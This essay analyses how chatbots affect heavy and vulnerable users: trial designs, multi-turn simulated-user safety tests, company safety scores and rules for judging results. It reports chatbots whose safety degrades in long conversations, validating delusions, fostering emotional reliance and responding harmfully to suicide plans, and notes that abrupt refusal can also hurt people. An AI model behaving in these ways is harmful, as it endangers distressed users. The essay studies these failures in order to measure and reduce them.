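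Existing trials were designed to limit risk to participants. Kirk and colleagues gave participants weekly educational material, a long debriefing, and a button to end a session and report harm, which people used only for technical problems. Fang and colleagues offered mental health resources with every survey. Keeping use to a few minutes a day also protected people, but it meant the trials didn't test the heavy use that people worry about.

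A better trial would recruit people who already use a chatbot heavily, so that the trial adds no exposure. Phang and colleagues argue that users should know about any experiment on their emotional well-being and opt in to it. With users' consent, a company could search its records for people in the top 1% by minutes of use over the previous three months. Researchers would separately recruit people who say they can't control their use, however much they use the chatbot, and confirm this in an interview. They would then randomly assign each person to continue as usual, to use a version of the chatbot designed to encourage less of a relationship, or to get help with cutting down gradually.

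Assigning people at random is fair because nobody yet knows which of these would leave them best off. An independent board should be able to end the trial early if one group does clearly worse, and anyone in crisis should get help at once, whichever group they are in. The researchers should keep following people who quit, and should count how many participants get much worse as well as calculating averages. They should also measure sleep, time with friends and what people can do without the chatbot.

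Such a trial is feasible. Detecting an effect of 0.2 SD takes 392 people in each group, or 490 if a fifth drop out. Three groups of heavy users and three of people who have lost control of their chatbot use would therefore need about 2,900 people. The top 1% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users is nine million people.

Such a trial would still be too small to detect rare disasters. If 0.07% of people show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, researchers would need about 34,000 people in each group to detect a doubling of that rate in one week. Only a company could run a trial that large, and it could do so without withholding protection it would otherwise have given. When it can't release a safety update to everyone at once, it could randomly choose which consenting users get the update first and compare them with the consenting users still waiting.

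## Testing a model under heavy-use conditions before release

A trial with heavy users takes months, and chatbots change faster than that. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant, a model for everyday chats, in May 2026, updated it twice by the end of June and replaced it in August. Developers therefore also need tests they can finish before a release. In these tests, a program plays the user, so nobody is at risk.

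### What single questions miss

The simplest safety test sends the model one message and scores the reply. This resembles how Ruth uses the model, since she asks for a recipe and leaves. Daniel stays for four hours, which at one message every two minutes is 120 messages a night. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that in long conversations "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT correctly points to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but many messages later gives an answer that goes against its safeguards.

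Long conversations are only part of the problem. A chatbot with a memory can carry a false belief from Monday's conversation into Thursday's, and a test that clears the memory before each conversation will miss this. Telling the office worker that his message sounds polite helps the first time, but repeating the same reply for the fortieth time that day feeds his habit. When a user's messages become more alarming in small steps, each one may look too mild to trigger a safeguard.

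Most tests are far shorter than heavy use. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, by Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, reports that newer tests tend to use five turns (a turn is one user message and the chatbot's reply), and the longer ones it describes use between 10 and 40. Harmful spirals often run to hundreds of turns over days or weeks. The paper argues that testers should score every turn, because a conversation can end with a sensible reply after thirty turns that encouraged a delusion.

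OpenAI's 40-turn test covered requests for instructions for suicide or self-harm. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer acceptable replies as the conversation got longer, while the October version was more consistent. OpenAI estimated at the time that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in difficult long conversations. This is progress, but Daniel would reach the fortieth turn in an hour and twenty minutes.

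### Building a test of heavy use

A developer first has to decide whom the program should imitate. With consent, it could build profiles from the records of its heaviest users and of people who can't control their use. The profiles would cover how often these people return, what they return to and how their messages change during the night. Some profiles should describe contented heavy users like the translator, because otherwise a model could pass by repeatedly telling everyone to log off.

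Published tests mostly start from clinical descriptions. For *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) wrote nine characters (personas) for a language model to play. The personas had depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress or an eating disorder, or belonged to the "incel" community of men who resent women for rejecting them. A clinical psychologist chose the most plausible versions.

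The next step is to simulate a user's history with the app as well as a conversation. Juneja and Lomidze tested Replika, a companion app, and had each simulated user persona exchange 40 rounds of small talk with it first, because such apps often behave differently with new and established users. They then ran 25 risky scenarios of up to 15 turns each. A second program checked whether each persona stayed in character and triggered a rewrite if it didn't.

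Of Replika's 1,674 replies, 15.2% were harmful. The rate reached 62.5% when personas with eating disorders talked about making up for what they had eaten, though that figure comes from only about 30 replies. The overall rate depends on how many risky scenarios the researchers chose to include, so it doesn't estimate how often Replika harms real users. The tone of the replies is more informative than the rate. Replika mostly expressed curiosity and care and almost never disapproval, which is pleasant in small talk but dangerous when someone describes starving herself.

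Testers usually have another language model, called a judge, score the resulting conversations, and they should check its scores against those of clinicians. But clinicians also disagree with each other. When OpenAI had them rate replies to distressed users as desirable or undesirable, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. Two people who each approved 80% of replies at random would agree 68% of the time, so matching one clinician is weak evidence that a judge is reliable. It would be better to have several clinicians score each conversation and check the judge on those where they agree.

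The judge also needs a description of the user. A suggestion to stay up and finish a project is harmless for most people, but not for someone who has slept three hours a night all week. Kempermann and colleagues compared a judge's safety ratings with and without such a description, using answers about health and money from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without it, the judge rated the answers about 5 out of 7, or "safe". When the description was of a highly vulnerable user, the rating of the same answers fell to 3, or "somewhat unsafe". For users with low vulnerability, the rating stayed the same or rose.

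They also added one, three or five facts about the user to the question to help the chatbot adapt its answer. They chose either the facts that professionals considered most relevant or those that users said they would be most likely to mention. Neither choice fully closed the gap. The size of the gap is uncertain, because the researchers did not formally compare the judge's scores with people's, and a judge that has just read a list of someone's troubles may mark down any answer. The study tested single answers, but the lesson applies even more to heavy users, who may reveal their circumstances over weeks.

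### Comparing chatbots in a simulated crisis

In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared companion apps with general chatbots under the same conditions. They wrote six personas, from a teenage boy to an elderly widow, each in two versions, one with suicidal thoughts and one with a suicide plan. Each version held ten 20-turn conversations with each of eight chatbots, 960 in total. Three of the chatbots were characters on Character.AI. GPT-5.4, used as a judge, counted instances of nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as validating harmful beliefs or discouraging contact with other people.

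| Chatbot | Conversations with at least five instances of harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "bully cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "best friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Grok recognised the risk in 85% of conversations but still responded badly. When personas moved from suicidal thoughts to plans, its rate of unsafe responses rose from 65% to 100%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 23.3% to 10%. A test that covered only suicidal thoughts would therefore have made Grok look safer than it was.

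Six experts reviewed the definitions of the harmful behaviours but did not check the judge's scores. Only four accepted the definition of "substituting professional care", the behaviour that increased most in companion apps at the planning stage. The researchers revised the definitions afterwards. GPT-5.4 may also score GPT-5.5 too leniently, since OpenAI makes both. These problems are very unlikely to explain the wide gap between Claude and the Character.AI therapist, but the difference between Claude and GPT-5.5 could easily be chance. The test is also more about vulnerable users than heavy ones, because 20 turns would take Daniel only 40 minutes.

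### The scores that companies report

In October 2025, OpenAI tested an update to GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations that suggested emotional reliance, meaning an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. An automated judge rated 97% of the new model's replies as following OpenAI's policy, compared with 50% for the earlier version, a 94% reduction in failures. OpenAI estimated that failures in real conversations fell by about 80%. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found 42% fewer undesired answers. The baselines differ, but quoting only the rise from 50% to 97% gives the most favorable of the three results.

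OpenAI has since moved to testing with simulated users who react to what the model writes. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety document published with the model, reports that 98.1% of GPT-5.5's replies in the emotional-reliance test followed the policy, up from 85.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. These scores count every reply, whereas OpenAI's standard tests score only the last reply in a fixed conversation, so the 98.1% isn't comparable with the earlier 97%.

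OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), published in August, gives these shares of replies that followed the policy:

| Simulated conversations about | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant (June update) | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 98.4% | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| Emotional reliance | 98.7% | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Self-harm | 81.6% | 96.7% | 90.1% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than the model it replaced on all three measures. OpenAI calls the results largely comparable because only the decline in the self-harm score was statistically significant. But failures on emotional reliance rose from 1.1% to 3.9% of replies, and the test may have been too small for that increase to reach statistical significance.

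The share of conversations with a failure could be much higher than 3.9%. Suppose each conversation had 20 replies. If the bad replies all came in the same few conversations, 3.9% of conversations would be affected. If every bad reply came in a different conversation, 78% would be. If failures were independent, the share would be

1 − 0.961²⁰ ≈ 55%.

For someone like Daniel, the share of conversations matters more, since one bad reply at the wrong moment may be enough.

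Comparing scores from different documents is also risky. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 92.4% for self-harm in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published in May, but by August its score was 81.6%. OpenAI explains that the comparison scores come from the latest versions of its models and that its tests and judges change. Whatever the cause, this difference is larger than the drop in score from GPT-5.5 Instant to GPT-5.6 Sol.

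OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that the new model matched or beat GPT-5.6 Sol on all its safety tests, with improvements in areas including emotional reliance among under-18s. Some of the tests use conversations in which no single message reveals that the user may be planning self-harm or violence. OpenAI ran these tests with and without a feature that combines warning signs from separate conversations. This setup comes closer to heavy use than anything in the 2025 tests.

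Anthropic's results are hard to compare with OpenAI's. The contents list of one Anthropic system card shows mental health headings for self-harm and disordered eating but none for emotional reliance. *Section 8*, an outsider's summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that 94% of the model's responses were appropriate in multi-turn tests on suicide and self-harm, compared with 64% for Claude Opus 4.6. The summary attributes the improvement to updated graders, so the model itself may have improved by less.

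Anthropic reported some regressions in the later Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in conversations about suicide and self-harm. It largely fixed them by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, the standing instructions that the model reads before a conversation. This fix doesn't automatically reach apps that other companies build on the same model. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 performed about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn conversations. For Google, the 35.8% that Liao and colleagues found for Gemini 3.1 Pro is an outside measure, but it can't be compared with OpenAI's figures because it counts conversations with repeated harm, while OpenAI's are shares of replies.

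### From a difficult test to real use

Companies make these tests difficult on purpose. In late 2025, OpenAI said its offline tests were close to a "worst case" and typically used very long conversations that already contained bad replies from past models. A failure rate of 3.9% in such a test doesn't mean that 3.9% of real replies are bad.

A test built from cases where earlier models failed favours the new model. Suppose an old model fails in 100 of 10,000 conversations and a new one fails in a different 100. If the developer tests both on the old model's failures, the old model scores 0% and the new one 100%, although they fail equally often. Such a test is useful for showing that a failure can happen and for checking whether the developer has fixed it. To learn whether the new model is safer overall, the developer also needs cases chosen without regard to earlier models' failures.

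OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a way to test a new model on real conversations before release. Researchers take past conversations from users who allow it, remove the last reply, have the new model write another and check it with automated labels. OpenAI forecast that disallowed replies about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. ChatGPT received 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, so 0.02% would be 500,000 replies a day, though the labels contain errors and other safeguards would stop some of these replies.

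This method has two weaknesses for heavy use. OpenAI gives every conversation an equal chance of selection, so long late-night conversations like Daniel's make up little of the sample. The company could fix that by repeating the exercise with conversations from its heaviest users. The second weakness is harder to fix. Replacing one reply can't show whether a new model would slowly talk Daniel into a delusion over 100 turns, because an older model wrote the other 99 replies.

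In the August results, GPT-5.6 Sol did worse with simulated users, but OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the model with real ones. The simulated users may have been unrealistic. Averaging may also explain the difference, because if the model had become worse only in long, emotional conversations, the average across all users would barely change. OpenAI said it would investigate, and separate results for heavy users would help show which explanation is right.

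### What 3,000 clean runs can rule out

Suppose a developer simulates 3,000 of Daniel's nights and finds no failures. If the true failure rate per night is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1%.

With the usual 95% confidence, the developer can rule out only failure rates above about 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1% a night, Daniel would have a 31% chance of at least one failure in a year.

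Testers need about 15,000 runs without a failure to rule out a failure rate above one in 5,000, and about 300,000 to rule out a rate above one in 100,000. If each run simulates a night of 120 replies, 300,000 runs produce 36 million replies, about 1.4% of the messages ChatGPT handled in one day in mid-2025. Long conversations cost more per reply, and judging them adds to the cost, but a large company can afford this for a major release.

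Independence is the harder condition to meet. Imagine that the 3,000 runs use six personas, 500 times each. If *m* is the number of runs per persona and *r* is the correlation between runs of the same persona, the runs are worth roughly

3,000 ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, that is about 59, and the developer can rule out only rates above about 5%. Six hundred personas with five runs each would be worth about 2,140. Running more copies of the same six people therefore adds little, and no number of runs says anything about kinds of users whom nobody thought to simulate.

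The judge's mistakes weaken the result further. If it misses a fifth of failures, 3,000 independent clean runs rule out only rates above 0.125%.

### Simulated users and real outcomes

The main objection to these tests is that a program playing Daniel differs from Daniel himself, since it doesn't get tired and has no friends to lose. Liao and colleagues chose 20 turns because most of their trial conversations had settled into a pattern by about 15, but that may reflect how the program behaves more than how people behave over months of conversation. Juneja and Lomidze had their personas fill in clinical questionnaires, and all scored in the severe or clinical range, but a model that has just read a description of a depressed person will answer like one. Comparing simulated conversations with transcripts donated by heavy users would be a stronger check.

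Even with perfect simulation, the scores would measure only the text of the conversation. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, complains that OpenAI's mental health tests check whether the model violated a policy instead of whether the response helped or harmed the user. Either a violation or harm can occur without the other. If a chatbot keeps Daniel up until four with friendly talk about history, every reply passes, but he still loses sleep. Abruptly refusing to continue when someone mentions suicide may also pass, but Morrin and colleagues point to evidence from psychotherapy and crisis lines that cutting people off can do harm. They also warn that clinicians can't reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript, and that the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least.

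They propose measuring people as well as text. After a short conversation, researchers would ask participants how certain they feel about a belief, whether they would consider evidence against it and how strongly they want to continue, then track their sleep and behaviour. For serious harm, clinicians would report suspected cases and invite patients to donate transcripts. With consent, researchers could link these transcripts to hospital admissions, medication changes and self-harm. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, similarly want researchers to treat the model as an intervention and measure how people change over time. They caution that programs that estimate someone's psychological state from their writing are weak substitutes for asking the person.

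These measurements take too long to finish before every release, but researchers could use them to find out which quick tests are reliable. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people were saddest to lose the second-warmest of the five versions of the model. Researchers could run all five through a simulated test of emotional reliance and check whether the scores match that result. A judge that looks for claims of feelings and affection would probably give the warmest version the worst score, and a developer who relied on that score might release the second-warmest version, which people found harder to give up.

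## Setting a pass rule that counts both heavy and ordinary users

A developer that has tested its chatbot on simulated heavy users, and perhaps on real ones, still needs a rule for deciding whether the results are good enough. Even if people like Daniel run the highest risk, the rule shouldn't judge the chatbot by them alone, because the highest-risk group often has only a minority of the cases.

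### Where most of the cases come from

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose illustrated this with Down's syndrome in *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985). Mothers under 30 had a risk of only 0.7 per 1,000 births, but they had so many of the babies that they accounted for 51% of cases. Mothers aged 40 and over had at least 18 times the risk but accounted for only 13% of cases. One consequence, which Rose called the "prevention paradox", is that a measure can greatly benefit a population while it "offers little to each participating individual". Later researchers mostly use the name for the pattern itself, in which many people at low risk produce more cases than a few at high risk.

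*Alcohol Consumption and the Preventive Paradox* (Kreitman, 1986) found that people who drank more than the "safe limits" experts recommended were at high risk, but made up only a minority of those harmed by alcohol. If everyone had kept to the limits, the gain would have been about the same as if the whole population had cut its drinking by 30%.

That finding depends on how researchers define a heavy drinker. Stockwell, Hawks and colleagues (1996), in *Unravelling the preventive paradox for acute alcohol problems*, showed that the paradox disappears when researchers classify people by how much they drank on their heaviest recent day instead of on average. Much of the harm came from people who usually drank little but sometimes got drunk. Average chatbot use could be misleading in the same way. Someone who averages ten minutes a day may have spent one whole night discussing a conspiracy,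 and a developer who ranks users by average use would attribute any resulting breakdown to light use. Developers should therefore record each user's heaviest day as well as their average.

### Two ways to reduce the harm

Imagine a chatbot with a million users. Harm here means a serious, lasting decline in health, work or relationships that a user would not have suffered without the chatbot.

| Users | Number | Yearly risk | Cases a year | Share of cases |
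|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 900,000 | 0.1% | 900 | 49% |
| Regular | 90,000 | 0.5% | 450 | 24% |
| Very heavy | 10,000 | 5% | 500 | 27% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 0.185% | 1,850 | 100% |

The very heavy users have 50 times the risk of light users. They make up 1% of users and 27% of cases, so the other 73% of cases occur among less heavy users.

Suppose the developer can make only one of two changes. A targeted change, such as better handling of very long conversations, would halve the risk for very heavy users and prevent 250 cases. A general change, such as making the model agree less readily with all users, would cut every user's risk by a fifth and prevent 0.2 × 1,850 = 370 cases. The general change would prevent 120 more cases, even though it would leave each very heavy user at higher risk than the targeted change would.

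The order reverses if the very heavy users' risk is high enough. If that risk is *h*, the targeted change prevents 5,000*h* cases and the general change prevents

0.2 × (1,350 + 10,000*h*) = 270 + 2,000*h*.

The two changes prevent the same number of cases when *h* is 9%, and the targeted change prevents more when *h* is higher. Nobody has measured this risk for a real chatbot, so we don't know whether it is above or below 9%.

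The result also depends on how big a reduction each change can achieve. Kesaite, Wardle and Rossow (2023), in *Gambling consumption and harm*, describe examples of both approaches. After Norway banned slot machines from accepting banknotes in 2006, young people gambled less often, whether they were light, moderate or heavy gamblers. Sweden rationed alcohol person by person from 1919 to 1955, which held down the heaviest drinking even when total consumption varied. The chatbot equivalents might be removing a feature that repeatedly prompts everyone to come back and setting a daily limit that only people like Daniel would reach.

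### Should every case count the same?

So far, each of the 1,850 cases has counted equally. Gambling researchers have argued for years about whether equal counting is reasonable, because some studies found that low-risk gamblers together suffer more harm than problem gamblers do.

Delfabbro and King (2017), in *Prevention paradox logic and problem gambling*, objected that such studies set the threshold for harm too low and confused behaviour with harm. They also criticised yes-or-no questions, which understate how often problem gamblers suffer. A yes-or-no question counts a person who lost sleep once the same as a person who loses it every night.

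Browne and Rockloff (2018), in *Prevalence of gambling-related harm provides evidence for the prevention paradox*, surveyed 1,524 gamblers about 72 harmful consequences. Most of these, including serious ones such as losing a job or suffering domestic violence, were more common among the lower-risk gamblers combined than among problem gamblers, though some severe and rare harms were exceptions.

Delfabbro, King and Georgiou (2020), in *Opportunity Cost and Gambling*, examined the list of harms itself and found that six of the ten that low-risk gamblers reported most often amounted to choosing one activity over another. For example, a gambler who reports spending less time with loved ones might be no worse off than someone who goes to football alone every week. They distinguish these choices from bad priorities, like paying bills late, and from actual damage, like worse performance at work.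 They would study all three but not weight them equally.

In reply, Browne, Rawat and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Gambling-Related Harm Measurement*, cite a survey in which people who reported any of five disputed "mild" harms had lower well-being and more distress. But they agree that researchers can get almost any answer by choosing which outcomes count. In one Australian survey limited to moderate and severe harms, problem gamblers accounted for about half of the harm. Their share was only 15% to 18% in estimates based on overall well-being or health. Those estimates may include trouble that has other causes, because researchers have yet to separate out conditions such as alcohol abuse, as Browne and colleagues acknowledge.

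Delfabbro and King's objection is strong for chatbots because almost everything people do with a chatbot replaces something else. Suppose the developer also counted users who said they read fewer books because of the chatbot, and these were 2% of light users, 5% of regular users and 20% of very heavy users. Counting them would add 24,500 cases and reduce very heavy users' share of cases from 27% to under 10%, without any change in users' lives.

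Weighting by severity has the opposite effect if heavy users' cases tend to be worse. Browne and colleagues report that one Australian study put the loss of health and well-being at 0.44 for problem gamblers, 0.29 for moderate-risk gamblers and 0.13 for low-risk ones, on a scale where 1 is the difference between full health and a life not worth living. If cases among very heavy, regular and light chatbot users had those weights, the total would be

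900 × 0.13 + 450 × 0.29 + 500 × 0.44 = 467.5.

The very heavy users would then account for 47% of the harm. The targeted change would prevent 110 units of harm and the general change 93.5, so the targeted change would now be better. More generally, if a case among very heavy users is on average *w* times as bad as one among everybody else, the targeted change is better when 250*w* is greater than 270 + 100*w*, that is, when *w* is above 1.8.

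Nobody has worked out such weights for chatbot users. A developer shouldn't assume that cases among light users, such as the woman on lithium, are mild, so it is safer to weight each case by what happened to the person than by how much they used the chatbot.

### Four possible rules

The limits below are arbitrary, and only serve to show how the rules differ:

- **A limit on the mean.** The average risk across all users must be no more than 0.2%.
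- **A limit for each group.** The risk must be no more than 0.15% for light users, 1% for regular users and 3% for very heavy users.
- **A limit on the average over the worst-off share.** The developer ranks users by risk, and the average among the top 5% must be no more than 1%. In finance, this kind of average is called conditional value at risk (CVaR), and it describes how bad losses are in the worst share of cases.
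- **The worst group alone.** The group with the highest risk must be at no more than 3%, and no other group matters.

For the chatbot as it stands, the worst-off 5% are the 10,000 very heavy users and 40,000 of the regular ones, so their average risk is

(10,000 × 5% + 40,000 × 0.5%) ÷ 50,000 = 1.4%.

The table applies the rules to the original chatbot and to four altered versions. In the last two, the targeted change has a side effect. It might, for example, make the model worse at answering short medical questions.

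| Version | Mean | Each group | Worst-off 5% | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.185%, pass | fail | 1.4%, fail | 5%, fail |
| Targeted change | 0.16%, pass | pass | 0.9%, pass | 2.5%, pass |
| General change | 0.148%, pass | fail | 1.12%, fail | 4%, fail |
| Targeted change, light users' risk doubles | 0.25%, fail | fail | 0.9%, pass | 2.5%, pass |
| Targeted change, everyone else's risk doubles | 0.295%, fail | fail | 1.3%, fail | 2.5%, pass |

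The limit on the mean applies the average-user standard to risk. It favours whichever change prevents the most cases, which here is the general change, and it passes the original chatbot despite the 5% risk to people like Daniel. A company could also lower its mean without making anyone safer, by adding the chatbot to a popular email program. If a million more people then used it once or twice a year, and 100 of them came to harm, the mean would fall from 0.185% to under 0.1% even though the number of cases rose.

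A limit for each group protects heavy users as the heavy-user standard does, and it also means that improvements for them can't offset new harm to light users. But reducing a risk that is already below its limit earns no credit. A company could also easily manipulate the rule if it draws the group boundaries. If "very heavy" meant the heaviest 5% of users instead of the heaviest 1%, the group's risk would be about 1.4% and the original chatbot would pass.

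Grouping people only by how much they use the AI would also miss many dependent users. Kesaite and colleagues describe a study in which the 4.2% of gamblers who spent the most included 46% of the problem gamblers. The pass rule therefore needs a separate limit for dependent users.

CVaR avoids fixed groups, but somebody still has to choose what share of users to count. With the worst-off 1%, the rule covers only the very heavy users, and with 100% it becomes a limit on the mean. The rule is also easier to pass when the developer knows less about who is at risk. A developer with no idea would give every user the same estimate of 0.185%, and the "worst-off" 5% would pass easily.

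Ranking people by what happened to them doesn't solve this when each person is either harmed or not. The worst-off 5% would include all 1,850 people harmed, so the harm rate in that group would be 3.7%, exactly 20 times the mean. Limiting that rate would therefore be the same as limiting the mean. CVaR makes more sense for graded outcomes such as well-being scores, although a trial can't show how much the chatbot changed each person's score.

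Judging by the worst group alone gives absolute priority to the people at highest risk. This rule would pass the version in the last row of the table, which harms 2,950 people a year, 1,100 more than the original. A company could also pass by closing the very heavy users' accounts, since the worst remaining group would have a risk of only 0.5%, but those 10,000 people might move to a rival. Because small groups can have bad results by chance, the rule also penalises a company that divides its users finely enough to find a problem.

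### How many people each rule needs

Suppose the developer makes the targeted change, with no side effects, and wants to show that the risk is under the limit with the usual 95% confidence interval. If it could simply count the cases, it would need to follow about

*p*(1 − *p*) × (1.96 ÷ *m*)²

people, where *p* is the risk and *m* is the gap between the risk and the limit. For the very heavy users, *p* is 2.5% and *m* is 0.5 percentage points, so it would need about 3,700 people.

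Some people would have got worse even without the chatbot. If that were true of 4% of every group, the developer would need a trial in which some users stop using it.

| Rule | People to follow if cases were obvious | People in each arm of a trial |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 38,000 | 1.9 million |
| Each group | 20,000 | 1.2 million |
| Worst-off 5% | 34,000 | 330,000 |
| Worst group | 3,700 | 15,000 |

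This service could not run any trial in the last column, because even the smallest needs 30,000 very heavy users and the service has only 10,000. A company with hundreds of millions of users could find enough people for any of these trials, but it would have little chance of persuading more than a million light users to give up a chatbot for a year.

A limit on the mean is therefore the hardest kind to check for a rare harm. A developer would do better to apply it to average well-being. A trial with about 6,300 people in each arm would probably detect an average loss of 0.05 SD, but it would still need a separate, deliberately large sample of heavy and dependent users to look for serious harm.

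### The shape of the curve

Choosing between rules would be easier if we knew the shape of the dose-response curve. Kesaite and colleagues explain that a curve that climbs steeply at the high end favours measures aimed at the heaviest users, while one that is straight or levels off early favours general measures.

A risk curve can look steep only because it spaces unequal categories of use evenly. Suppose light users in the example average 5 minutes a day, regular users 25 and very heavy users 250. Their risks of 0.1%, 0.5% and 5% seem to rise sharply at the end if the three groups are evenly spaced, but each daily minute adds the same 0.02 percentage points, so the curve is a straight line. Kesaite and colleagues found this problem in gambling research. Several studies that reported steep curves had treated unequal categories of gambling as equally wide, while the two that avoided the mistake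 found curves that were straight or levelled off.

Parikh, McCormick and colleagues suggest in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that moderate chatbot use may be beneficial and extreme use harmful. Company records alone can't confirm this hypothesis because they leave out people who don't use AI. Parikh and colleagues compare relying on such records to studying smoking using only data on people who buy cigarettes.

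The largest survey shows little sign that depressive symptoms rise steeply with heavier use. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, questioned 20,847 people in spring 2025. On a depression scale from 0 to 27, people who used AI every day scored 1.08 points higher than those who never used it, and people who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher. The difference between the two figures could easily be due to chance.

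However, the top category contained 5.3% of adults, most of whom probably used AI far less than Daniel does. If one in a hundred of them scored 10 points higher because of heavy use, the category's average would rise by only 0.1 points. Perlis and colleagues also stress that depression may lead people to use AI more. In another American survey, *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (2026), people with moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety had 1.7 times the odds of using AI for mental health support.

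*Beyond Frequency* (2026), a survey of Chinese university students, found no link between how often they used AI and their depressive symptoms. Using it to search for information was associated with slightly fewer symptoms, and using it for chat or companionship with slightly more. But the average frequency was 4.27 on a five-point scale, so there were few light users to compare with. Rose used smoking to illustrate this general problem. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, studies comparing individuals would lead us to conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease.

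Studies that followed people over time don't settle the matter either. Zhao and colleagues found no detectable link between daily time on AI and how much stopping reduced loneliness, but they excluded anyone who used ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day, so their result doesn't cover the lightest users. In the Character.AI follow-up, Zhang and colleagues found no direct link between early intensity and later well-being. Kirk and colleagues found that attachment peaked at moderate warmth, but their curve relates attachment to how the model behaves, not to how long people talk to it.

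None of this evidence rules out a steep rise in serious harm among the heaviest 1% of users or shows that light use is harmless.

### Counting what users lose

A safer chatbot can also be less useful. If the developer reduces harm by reducing use, the shape of the curve determines how much use people must give up for each case prevented. On the straight line above, cutting one minute a day removes about six hours of use a year and lowers a person's risk by 1 in 5,000. Preventing one case therefore means giving up about 30,000 hours of use, whether the hours come from Daniel or are spread across thousands of people like Ruth.

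So if the line is straight, the best hours to cut are the ones people value least. Daniel might hardly miss his fourth hour, at two in the morning, while a woman who can't use her hands may need her chatbot all day. If the curve is steep, each hour cut from very heavy use prevents more harm, which strengthens the case for a limit aimed at heavy users.

The trial by Zhao and colleagues suggests that some of the lost benefits may be smaller than people expect. People who gave up AI for two weeks did not clearly work more or fewer hours, and two weeks after the ban ended they felt more competent and independent than the comparison group. But hours worked don't measure how much people got done, and the trial left out anyone who wouldn't give up AI for $40 a week.

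A general change also has to be very safe, because it affects so many people who would not have been harmed without it. Medical researchers use the number needed to treat, which is the number of people who must be treated to prevent one case. *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* (2025) explains that this number is lower when doctors treat only high-risk people. In the example, the targeted change affects 40 people for each case it prevents, while the general change affects about 2,700.

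If the general change seriously harmed just 0.04% of users, perhaps by making the model withhold useful medical advice, it would cause 400 cases and prevent 370. Rose describes a trial in which the cholesterol-lowering drug clofibrate seems to have killed more people than it saved, even though only about one in 1,000 people a year had a fatal complication. Rose was more willing to presume that a measure was safe if it removed a harmful exposure than if it added a new protection. By that reasoning, a developer needs less evidence to remove a plea for users to stay than to add a message that interrupts them.

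Targeted restrictions can also do more harm than good. If a daily limit halved the very heavy users' risk but left 3% of them seriously worse off because they had relied on the chatbot, it would prevent 250 cases and cause 300. A pass rule should count those 300 cases along with the others.

### A rule for now

Until we know how risk rises with use, the most defensible rule combines a limit on the mean with a limit for each group. The limit on the mean guards against harm spread thinly over ordinary users if risk rises in a straight line or levels off early. The group limits protect the heaviest users if risk rises steeply. We would need to know that serious harm wasn't concentrated in a few people before using the mean alone, and that light use was safe before using only the worst group. CVaR may become the better choice once we can predict individual risk well.

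Because of the sample sizes discussed above, the limit on the mean should apply to average well-being, and the group limits to serious harm. Very heavy users, identified by both their average and their heaviest day, should have separate limits, as should dependent users, identified by interviews about control and distress. Someone outside the company should fix the groups and limits before seeing any results. If a group is too small for a clear result, the developer should report the result as unknown, not as a pass, and keep following those users.

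The main objection to the group limits is that they can force a developer to choose the less effective change. In the example, the general change prevents 120 more cases than the targeted one but fails because very heavy users would still have a 4% risk. Rose thought that protecting high-risk people seldom conflicted with reducing everyone's risk, and a developer that could make both changes would cut the total from 1,850 cases to 1,280 and meet every limit. If it can make only one, the group limits require the targeted change, which leads to 150 fewer cases a year among very heavy users than the general change would, but 270 more among everyone else. Someone who counts every case equally would reject that trade. It is easier to defend if very heavy users' cases are at least 1.8 times as severe as other users' cases, and a developer could find out whether they are.

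## Whether a model should behave differently with heavy users

If a chatbot fails its safety limit for very heavy users, the developer has to change it for everyone or only for some people. The developer could make the model less flattering to all users, or have it respond differently depending on what a person says or how they have used it over months. Other options are to remind people to take breaks, limit their hours or steer them towards other people.

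### Two people with the same hours

Nadia and Martin each talk to the same chatbot from 8 p.m. to 1 a.m. every night for three weeks. Nadia is a programmer whose team has to ship a product at the end of the month. Martin's wife died in the spring. He talks to the chatbot about her and has stopped going to the Thursday card game where he used to see his friends.

If two people each use a chatbot for five hours a night, or 35 hours a week, a trigger based on hours of use will flag both or neither. If only one of them talks about grief, a trigger based on topic would separate them, but grief is not a sign of dependence. A widower who talks about his wife every night and still plays cards on Thursdays may be doing well.

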